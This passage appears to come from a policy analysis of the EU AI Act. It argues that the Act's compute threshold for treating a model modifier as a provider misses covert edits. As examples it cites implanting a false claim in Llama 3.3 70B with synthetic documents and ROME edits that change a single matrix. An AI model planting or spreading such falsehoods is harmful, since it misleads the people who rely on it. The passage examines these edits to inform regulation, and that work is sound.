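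Covert edits fall far below that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim in this model with 20 million tokens of synthetic documents and a similar number of web pages. A ROME edit needs only a brief calculation on one matrix.

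The threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare small developers paperwork, since most fine-tuning is harmless. But computing power is a poor measure of how much an edit could mislead people. Under these guidelines, the publisher of a model with one planted falsehood wouldn't have a provider's duty to document the change.

Article 15 of the Act, which Youssef and colleagues point to, is more relevant because it requires measures against malicious alteration. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as an employer's tool for screening job applicants, but usually not to a general chatbot that recommends one firm's products.
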